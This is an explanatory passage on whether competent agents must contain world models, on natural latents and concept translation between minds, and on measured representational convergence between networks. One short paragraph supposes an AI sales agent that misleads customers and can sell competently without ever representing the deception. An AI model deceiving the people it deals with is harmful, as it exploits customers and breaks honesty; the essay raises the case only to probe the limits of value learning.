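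A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose length is its *depth*. A composite goal gives the agent a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine in a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent has a failure rate *δ* if, for every composite goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. The failure rate is therefore relative to the best possible agent, rather than the share of attempts that fail. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 10% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must achieve it at least 9.6% of the time.

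The proof recovers *P* from the agent's choices between alternatives. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a robot's push opens a certain door, but she can only give the robot goals and observe its first action. She gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it presses a blue button and the door then opens on at most *k* of the next 25 pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens on more than *k*. After pressing a button, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so it should press the button with the better odds of success.

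She repeats this with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the chance of at most 6 openings is about 34%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 51%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.04 has to press red for every *k* up to 6 and blue from 7 onwards. The engineer estimates the probability as 7/25, or 0.28.

Brooks's strategy of looking and reacting would not help the robot, because it has to press a button before it sees any push. The theorem's strength comes from this constraint. A task that allows easy retries can be done with much less knowledge than one that requires commitment in advance, such as launching a rocket.

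With *P̂* as the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The 25 pushes correspond to a depth of 51, with one step for the button and two for each push. For *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.04, the denominator is 50 × 0.96 = 48. If *P* = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/48), or about 0.10.

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (*δ* = 0.9) also gives an error of at most 0.10 for *P* = 0.5 if it does so up to depth 501. Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general, long-horizon agent without also producing a world model. The result can also be read as a limit on AI, since an agent cannot have this kind of competence in an environment too complicated for it to model.

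Richens and colleagues also consider a different case, a short-sighted agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state but has no guaranteed competence beyond that. It needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the desired states, and this ranking puts no limits on any single probability. A doctor could know that one drug is more likely than another to work by tomorrow without knowing how likely either is to work.

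Neither result applies to a language model that has only been pretrained, because it outputs probabilities and does not choose actions to reach a goal. Researchers can directly measure how accurately it predicts text, but that does not by itself show how much it must know about the world the text describes.

### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of increasing depth. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The method still worked well on average:

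| Goal depth setting | Mean error, 500 training steps | Mean error, 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Going from 50 to 600 made little difference, probably because the agents' own knowledge had become the limit. A total of 10,000 steps, spread evenly, gives 100 observations of each combination of state and action. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 observations differs from 0.2 by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remained.

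These agents had explicit world models, which they learned from the data and used to plan. The method used only their choices, so its success shows that it can recover an existing model, even from agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. This is not evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one. Evidence for that has to come from the proof or from studies of other systems.

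### Rare but decisive facts

The bound limits only the absolute error, which can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. The next table uses a failure rate of 0.04 throughout. Its last column gives the depth at which the bound falls to a tenth of the event's probability.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 51 | Error as a multiple of the probability | Depth needed for 10% accuracy |
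|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 | about 210 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.6 | about 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2 | about 21,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0065 | 6.5 | about 208,000 |

For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error is more than six times that probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions, and they expect agents with limited horizons to have sparse models that cover mainly the common ones.

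In a fragile domain, such a transition may be the one that matters. Suppose a valve has a one in a thousand chance of bursting each time it opens, and a plan requires opening it 1,000 times, replacing the valve after any burst. The chance of at least one burst is about 63%. A model with a burst probability of zero per opening predicts no bursts, while a model whose probability is 0.0065 too high predicts that at least one burst is almost certain. Neither model would help much in deciding whether to build a plant that relies on the valve.

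An agent can be ignorant and still competent at the goals in the proof, though a loose upper bound does not by itself prove this. In 25 trials, an outcome with a probability of 0.001 fails to occur 97.5% of the time, so the better bet is always "at most *k*", even for *k* = 0. An agent would make all of these choices correctly whether its model put the probability at zero or at 2%.

An agent that met the theorem's condition for *all* goals of depth 51 may need much more accurate knowledge of its environment. Suppose the environment also contains a transition that works like a fair coin. The agent could then be given a goal that it can meet either by getting the rare outcome on a single try or by tossing ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1/1,024. The failure rate is relative to the best possible success rate, so the agent has to choose well even when both options nearly always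 fail. If any of a long list of 25-toss sequences counts as success instead of ten heads, the list can be chosen so that its total probability is close to almost any value. The agent's choices then reveal the rare outcome's probability to within about 4% of its value.

But no realistic training process would enforce this. It takes tens of thousands of attempts to tell a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, and developers mostly train and test agents on tasks the agents complete fairly often. So the competence developers measure gives little assurance that an agent has learned rare facts, unless someone deliberately includes tasks that depend on them.

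The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also fits fragile domains poorly, because it rules out permanent mistakes such as a patient's death or a rocket's explosion. The proof relies on this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state repeatedly to retry an action.

### Agents with hidden information

Real agents do not see the whole state of the world, least of all what other people are thinking. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents and to agents that choose partly at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that picks either button with equal probability already gets at least half the best possible success without revealing anything about its model of the world.

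The new bound is also looser. At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.04, it is about 0.18 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.067 for one with probability 0.001. Cifuentes separately shows that, for agents that do not randomize, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model, so the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

Cifuentes calls the result for hidden states "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first action, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state. It needs knowledge only to choose the first action, and it may never find out that it has achieved the goal.

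Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. An agent that sees nothing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

This exposes a weakness in the whole approach. The goals in these proofs are close to bets on the probabilities the theorist wants to recover, so it is not very surprising that an agent that always bets well has learned them. The original theorem is less open to this complaint, because choosing between attempting a difficult repair and looking for an engineer is an ordinary decision. But the guarantee is still limited by the range of goals at which the agent is competent.

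In all these results, the agent is told which goal it has, and in the 2024 theorem also which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know their goal but have to infer from experience which of several environments they are in. Suppose an agent passes through the same state in two environments, and the best actions there are different and clearly better than the alternatives. The paper proves that if the agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory when it reaches that state must differ between them.

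How much it must differ depends on four quantities: how far the agent falls short of the best score (*ε*), how much worse the wrong action is (*g*), the probability *ρ* of reaching the state, and the discount *γ* that the agent applies to rewards for each step of delay. If it arrives after *t* steps in both environments, the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory is at least

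1 − 2*ε*/(*ργᵗg*).

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With *ε* = 0.02, *g* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and *t* = 10, the distance is at least 0.91.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. In half the episodes the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told which half it is in. An agent without memory reached the right end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it would have got by always committing to one arm. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. (One of the agents that was told about the controls managed only 78%, so difficulties in training probably explain some of the shortfall.)

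When the agents first reached the fork, they had not yet had a chance to find out whether the controls were swapped, so a linear probe on their activations did no better than chance at detecting it. On later visits, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and stayed at chance for the agent without it. The information that the theorem requires therefore had a simple embedding in the agents with memory, though the task had only one hidden fact to remember.

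Distinguishing two environments requires much less than having a model of either. To recover transition probabilities from an agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a set of goals that test one-step predictions. In the experiment, a small network was trained to predict the next position at the fork from the memory of a recurrent agent, which carries its memory from step to step. The network was wrong 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common next position would have been wrong 46% of the time. The memory therefore contained a partial model at best.

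### From recoverable information to a concept of what people want

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the premise. An engineer could recover the transition probabilities from the table by the method above, although it contains nothing that looks like a model. Thobani's worry about calling too many things internal models therefore still applies to some extent, even though the recovered probabilities in this case do predict the environment.

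No physical system could store that table, because the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent has to compress it, and a model of the environment is an efficient way to do so. This makes an internal model plausible, but the theorem does not establish what form the model takes or whether its key concepts have simple embeddings. A system can predict well without having the concepts one expects, as with the orbit-predicting network that Vafa and colleagues studied.

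Richens and colleagues see advantages in working from behaviour, since their method needs no access to a model's weights or activations and no trained probe, which might itself learn some of what it is meant to detect. However, the method can underestimate an agent that has an accurate world model but plans badly, because the agent will make poor choices. A probe might still find the world model in such an agent.

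They also suggest that using interventions as evidence for a world model risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to an edited internal state must already have a causal model. This seems too strong, because an edit can fail to change behaviour in the predicted way, so the test does provide evidence about whether the representation controls what the agent does.

The method also produces a model built from whatever states the theorist chose. If one of them is "the patient is better off", an agent that reliably brings it about through long sequences of actions must be able to predict it. But somebody first has to define that state, or at least recognize it well enough to judge whether the agent succeeded. The theory of natural latents (hidden variables that different learners should be able to recover) is an attempt to answer the separate question of whether agents left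 to themselves would divide the world into the states people use.

These theorems cover people only as part of the environment, and only if success depends on predicting them. A robot in a sealed warehouse can be extremely competent and know nothing about human psychology, but an agent that negotiates contracts over several months needs to predict how people react to offers, delays and broken promises. The 2025 theorem and the extension by Cifuentes also assume fixed transition probabilities, whereas people change over time, partly in response to AI systems.

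Even an agent that depends heavily on people may not need to represent every distinction that matters to them. Yamin and colleagues treat two environments as equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both for every relevant goal, even if the environments work differently. For a sales agent, a satisfied customer and a misled one may be equivalent if both pay and neither comes back. An agent with longer-term goals has to tell them apart if misled customers later complain or warn others. If the deception never comes to light, the agent can sell competently without representing it, and would need to represent it only if its goals explicitly covered honesty.

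## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

An agent can have an accurate model of its environment and still describe that environment in terms nobody else uses. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the idea that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while differing completely in their internal structure. For example, one model of two particles might track the position of each, while another tracks the midpoint between them and the displacement from one to the other. No observation could favour either model, because each set of numbers can be calculated from the other. If an AI's model of people differed from ours in a similar way, it might predict everything they do without having a variable for what they value.

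In practice, minds seem to agree on concepts far more often than this problem would suggest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Trained networks also contain many concepts that people recognize, and separately trained networks seem to resemble each other internally. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when such agreement is guaranteed.

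### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is an attempt to explain the agreement. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on fairly small summaries of the world that are useful for prediction.

A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarizes everything about a thing that matters far away, and if the summary does not depend much on what exactly counts as "far away". The standard example is a tree seen from a distance. The positions of its molecules and the exact pattern of its bark affect the air and light around it, but the random motion of the air in between drowns out nearly all of those effects before they reach the observer, while information about the tree's rough size and shape still gets through. *Alignment By Default* makes the same point about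 the butterfly whose wingbeat alters a hurricane's path. A forecaster cannot use information about one butterfly without knowing what all the others are doing. The concept "tree" also summarizes what one tree reveals about trees elsewhere, such as that they have roots and grow from seeds.

Whether a summary is natural therefore depends on the environment as well as the object. A tree's DNA sequence predicts a great deal about distant trees in a world full of its relatives, but most of the sequence would predict nothing far away if the world contained only that tree.

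*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, gives a cleaner example from physics, a gas in a box. Every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer with slightly imperfect knowledge soon loses track of everything except the quantities that collisions leave unchanged. The best available predictions then depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A superintelligence would face the same limit as a person unless it could measure the starting state perfectly.

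### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell make the idea precise by imagining two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who model the same two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. These could be two regions of space, or one region at two different times. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but each explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly, and their latent variables may differ. Alice wants to be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

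Two conditions decide whether she can be:

- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows the latent *Λ*, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*). The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another.
- *Redundancy.* *X*₁ alone is enough to determine *Λ*, and so is *X*₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch reveals the colour.

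A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The central theorem is that if *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *R* is redundant across them, then *M* determines *R*.

The proof is short in the exact case. Redundancy means that some function *f*₁ computes *R* from *X*₁, and some function *f*₂ computes *R* from *X*₂. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent for any fixed value of *M*, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But both equal *R*, and two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. So *R* has only one possible value for each value of *M*.

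Alice gets what she wants if her latent is natural. Her latent is then redundant, and because Bob's mediates, his determines hers, whatever else his model contains. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Natural latents are also the only latents that give Alice this assurance. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once *X*₁ is known, it gives no further information about *X*₂. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if *X*₁ alone determined it. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

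Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures errors in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. If mediation fails by *ε*₁ bits and redundancy by *ε*₂ bits, someone who knows *M* has at most *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂ bits of uncertainty about *R*.

### Temperature and a biased coin

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to a perfect natural latent. It can be estimated from any large enough chunk of the gas, and chaotic motion makes the details of separate chunks independent given the temperature. For a simple gas, an estimate from *N* molecules has a typical relative error of about √(2/(3*N*)), which is 8% for a hundred molecules and less than one part in a million for a trillion.

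Wentworth and Lorell give a less exact numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, here the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. Someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most twice that much uncertainty about the median, or about 0.12 bits.

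A rough calculation explains the figure of 0.058. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the median's two possible values are then roughly equally likely, which is about one bit of uncertainty.

But the median is not a natural latent, because it explains too little. A batch with 900 heads makes another batch with about 900 heads likely, and the median records only that heads were in the majority. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, of which the median accounts for about 0.9. One could replace it with a finer label by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and recording which interval contains the first batch's proportion of heads:

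| Number of intervals | Doubt about the label after seeing the other batch (bits) | Shared information left unexplained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | under 0.1 |

A coarse label is easy to recover from either batch but misses most of the information the batches share. If the label is fine enough to capture nearly all of that information, the label found from one batch can no longer be reliably recovered from the other. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, because they also give a more precise estimate of the bias, which leaves more shared information for the label to capture. The remaining uncertainty matters little in this example, because with a hundred intervals it affects only the second decimal place of the bias.

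Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker definition, the *stochastic* natural latent, which does not require either observation to determine the latent. A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates it with a cold room that fogs a mirror and gives someone goosebumps. The temperature explains why the two go together, but neither reveals the exact temperature. If the mirror fogs at roughly the temperatures that cause goosebumps, however, each reveals a coarser variable, whether the room is cold enough to cause both. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025 that such a coarser variable always exists, to a comparable approximation. They later found an invalid step they could not repair, and posted a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem does not depend on this result, but how widely it applies does. In the post announcing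 *Natural Latents*, they say that an earlier paper based on the weaker definition had much less satisfying guarantees.

### A translation may exist and still be useless

"Bob's latent determines Alice's" means only that a function from his latent to hers exists, and that function may be very hard to find or compute. For example, Bob can use the position and velocity of every molecule in a region as his latent. Alice's concept of temperature is then a function of his latent, as the theorem requires, but his model is no easier to read than the molecule-by-molecule simulation of a human in Wentworth's thought experiment. The theorem alone therefore doesn't provide a simple embedding.

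Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed the theory in 2023, illustrate the gap with cryptography. Some one-to-one functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Their output contains all the information in the input, but nobody can recover the input from it in a reasonable time. The two networks that Liu and colleagues trained on orbits show a milder form of the gap, since both predicted the planet's path but each represented a different concept cleanly.

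Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said that representation had become his main topic. The question of which representations are natural was still unsolved at the end of 2025, when *The Plan* listed it among the next problems, along with the laws that connect high-level variables. For example, a natural latent might pick out pressure and temperature without showing how one depends on the other.

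So the claim that real networks will use natural latents internally rests on an informal argument. The natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two observations, because every such variable must contain all of its information. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and has limited room to pass information along, should therefore tend to store something close to the natural latent. A system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs also has a reason to track information it can recover from many of its inputs. Wentworth and Lorell present both points as intuitions. These intuitions seem reasonable for networks under real pressure to compress, but much weaker for very large ones, which may have room to store a mediator mixed with a lot of other information.

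### Who divides up the world

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on what *X*₁ and *X*₂ are. Chan, Lang and Jenner show why this matters with two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to its right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But if someone describes the same system by the particles' midpoint and the displacement between them, the redundancy disappears because the displacement doesn't reveal the side, although nothing about the particles has changed.

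Wentworth replied that space and time provide a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. Nearby things influence each other directly, so it would be perverse to use variables that mix five distant patches of the world. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the particles' distances from it. Wentworth's answer seems good enough for trees and gases, but it gives less guidance about human behaviour, which one could divide by person, moment or subject. Each division may have different natural latents.

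Even with an agreed division, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some value can be determined with certainty from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, and the two are independent given that value. The heights of two brothers don't meet this condition. Their parents' genes and the conditions at home explain most of the resemblance, but neither can be determined from one brother's height.

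Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023. He shares the hope that human concepts might resemble energy in a gas, a concept that even a superintelligence has to use, but he found the mathematics oversold. One of the main theorems at the time held only for infinitely many variables, and Soares objected that real collections, such as all the windows in the world, are finite. The 2025 theorem meets this objection, since it needs just two observables and states its errors explicitly. His deeper complaint was that another of Wentworth's results assumed that a small summary of the data exists, when the interesting question is why such summaries are so common. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation, because it describes what follows if a natural latent exists but not when one will exist.

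There may also be far too many natural latents. Robert Adragna points out that each subset of a collection of dogs, such as the grey dogs with three legs, has its own shared properties that could qualify as a natural latent. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. A learner with limited capacity will presumably keep the few categories that most improve its predictions, and those depend on what it has to predict. Soares similarly thinks that once the definition of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many of them, and that the ones a mind notices will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives.

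### Whether human values qualify

Wentworth argues that the accidental origins of human values don't rule them out as a natural abstraction. Evolution assembled them from whatever impulses happened to help genes spread, but the insides of a tree are just as accidental, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction because the concept includes only the information about a tree that is relevant elsewhere. "Human" is one for the same reason, since it summarizes what we can learn from one person about people far away.

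He does not claim that values are a natural abstraction in quite this sense. He expects them to be part of the information in the concept of a human, roughly as branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. Because networks have so often found simple embeddings of messy things, he gave about a 70% chance in 2020 that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He was most unsure how to treat properties of natural abstractions, rather than the abstractions themselves. He also had significant doubts about whether natural abstraction is the right way to think about the subject. Even if it isn't, he thought the networks' record gave a simple embedding of values a reasonable chance.

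The 2025 conditions can be applied to the doubt about properties. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the lives of two strangers. Someone who knew one life could infer with near certainty that the other person avoids burns, wants company and grieves for the dead. They could infer much less about whether the other person would give up income for free time or want to live to be 200. So a latent that is redundant across people contains roughly what nearly everyone shares and leaves out what they differ on.

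One could instead let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two halves of one person's life, which would recover more of what is particular to her. But for the halves to be independent given the latent, the latent has to contain everything about her that persists, including her memories, health, skills and beliefs. The theorem then guarantees that this whole latent can be translated, but not that her values can be translated separately. A spinning gear is a simpler example of the same problem. Every patch of it reveals both its speed and its temperature, so the pair can be translated between minds. But a mind could instead store the product and the ratio of the two numbers, which would lose no information, and have no variable for the speed itself.

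Wentworth and Lorell have made some progress on separating the parts of a summary. According to *The Plan*, this can sometimes be done by looking for components that are natural across different chunks of the system, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit. Doing this for values would require finding chunks of behaviour in which a person's values recur but her beliefs and habits do not. Such chunks are hard to think of, since nearly every choice depends on all three.

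One counterargument is that people can make a concept natural by acting on it. Legal ownership leaves no physical mark on a house, but it helps predict who will live there, repair it and go to court over it. What people value also affects distant events through trade, law and writing, so tracking it would help a system predict human affairs. A comment under *The Plan* objects that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural only for minds built like ours. Even then, it would be useful for an AI to learn how people use those words, though it might apply them differently in unfamiliar cases.

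Together, these arguments support Wentworth's estimate much better for the broad outline of what people want than for the details. His 70% also applies only to a simple embedding, not to how accurate that embedding would be in circumstances unlike those in the training data.

### Small errors and better predictors

The approximate theorem may give the least protection where a domain is fragile, because every bit of uncertainty counts equally, whatever it is about. Suppose Alice's latent is whether a plan is acceptable, and Bob's latent determines this correctly except in one case in 10,000, where it gives no clue. The average uncertainty is 0.0001 bits, almost 600 times smaller than the uncertainty about Carol's median. But in the earlier example of the learned score, errors at this rate were enough to spoil a search through 30,000 plans.

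A related difficulty is that a variable can be a natural latent under one probability distribution but not under another. For a planet alone with its sun, the shape and timing of the orbit are a good natural latent because they can be worked out from either half of the planet's recorded path. They stop being one when another heavy body disturbs the orbit. Similarly, a concept of human welfare that worked well on all of recorded history could stop working if an AI changed society a great deal.

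The requirement that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions also becomes harder to meet as AI improves. The theorem assumes that they agree exactly about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they may disagree about everything else. An AI that was much better than people at predicting human behaviour would disagree with them about the observations from which their concept of values comes, so the theorem cannot guarantee that they would agree on concepts. This does not make such agreement unlikely. Modern physics, for example, still uses the concept of temperature, although it predicts far more than nineteenth-century physics did.

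### Looking for natural latents in trained networks

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that a hypothesis about what real minds do had so much theory behind it and no major experiment. Wentworth's own early experiments were small. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, a few examples that the network got wrong or barely got right swamped the effect he was looking for. He had more success translating features between simple networks that generate images, but learned little about how those networks work internally.

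The informal experiments in *in search of natural features* use GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a different test of naturalness, based on the idea that a network will correct small errors in structure that matters to its computation but not in incidental structure. The author was surprised that such a simple method worked, but calls the results preliminary and asks readers to look for bugs. Even if the results hold up, they concern what matters to one network's computation, and do not show that the features meet the conditions for a natural latent or that another network would share them.

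A direct test would start with a feature already found in a network's activations. Researchers would split the inputs into two parts, such as the two halves of a long document. They would first check for redundancy, meaning that either half alone is enough to recover the feature. This is fairly easy with a probe. They would then check for mediation, meaning that the halves are independent once the feature is known. This is much harder, because the two halves of a document are related in many ways and a single feature will explain only a few of them.

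Few people work on such tests. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the whole subject. It also lists alternative theories, including Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*. *The Plan* calls the study of how networks come to represent the structure of their environment "much more wide open" than the study of the physical systems themselves.

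## What has been measured: similarity between models, and between models and people

Very few researchers have tested large networks for natural latents, but many have measured whether separately trained networks represent things in similar ways. Based on such measurements, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and networks trained on either are supposed to recover the same underlying reality.

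### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks usually have different numbers of activations, and individual activations in one don't correspond to individual activations in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network. They give both networks the same *n* items, find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network's activations, and count how many of those neighbours are the same in both. To compare an image model with a language model, they use captioned photographs, giving the photograph to the image model and the caption to the language model.

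Here is an invented example with *n* = 5 and *k* = 2:

| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Car | bus, cat | bus, dog | 0.5 |
| Bus | car, cat | car, dog | 0.5 |

The neighbour overlap is the average of the last column, 0.7. The formula is (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)|/*k*, where *N*_A(*i*) is the set of item *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in network A. The score is only 0.2 above the chance level, which is the average score for unrelated networks. Chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) = 0.5 here because each item's two neighbours come from only four candidates. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, it is about 0.01.

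Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on photographs of places. The models that did best on a separate set of visual tasks were the most alike, while the weak ones differed from both the strong ones and each other. They also compared language models with image models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with a leading image model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

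The highest overlap between a language model and an image model was 0.16. This is about sixteen times chance, but the two models still share fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference. Some of it probably comes from what captions leave out, since more detailed captions raised the score.

### Why networks might converge

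Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Their learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. The similarity it learns to assign to observations *a* and *b* equals, apart from a constant, log[*P*(*a*, *b*)/(*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))], which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If each event in the world produces one picture and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event, then pictures and sentences have the same statistics, so a learner trained on either will arrive at the same similarities.

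Huh and colleagues estimated the similarity between colours from how often they occur together in images, and compared the result with the similarities language models learn from text. Both roughly matched the similarities people perceive.

The proof fails when pictures and sentences carry different information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". This is a serious limitation for human values, since much of what matters about a promise or consent is invisible in a picture. Such cases also lack the redundancy that natural latents require. Huh and colleagues add that developers often want AI to resemble human reasoning and that available hardware favours certain designs, so some of the convergence may reflect the industry's choices. The test items matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both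 the network and the data it is processing, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why their representations align.

### The dispute over chance agreement

Neighbour overlap depends only on the items closest to each item. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another and scores the match from 0 to 1. CKA also rises with model quality, which seemed to show that networks converge on the overall arrangement of items as well as on local neighbourhoods.

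*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. CKA increases with the number of activations relative to the number of test items, even for pure noise. Two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 4,096 activations for each of 1,024 items, would have a CKA of about 0.8. The chance level is lower for real networks, whose activations vary mainly along fewer directions, but it still tends to grow with network size. Deeper networks also have an advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers allow more lucky matches.

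To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs. They then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An observed score *s* becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if *s* is below *c*.

They applied this to 204 pairs of models, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 image models. The correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and quality stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

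But the correction may have removed a real trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. For example, a small model might have a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one 0.55 and 0.40. The correction gives them scores of 0.29 and 0.25, which reverses their order. The threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance agreement, which may not be the pair where the two networks match best. If it measured chance agreement at the best-matching pair, the reversal would be reasonable.

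Shi and colleagues measured how strongly CKA rises with size in four families of language models:

| Family | Parameters | Correlation with size, uncorrected | Correlation with size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

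When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. This is good evidence that the search over layers matters, but it doesn't establish global convergence. They had also predicted that LLaMA-1's trend would hold if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it fell to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so scores unrelated to model size would still increase with each step in size one time in six.
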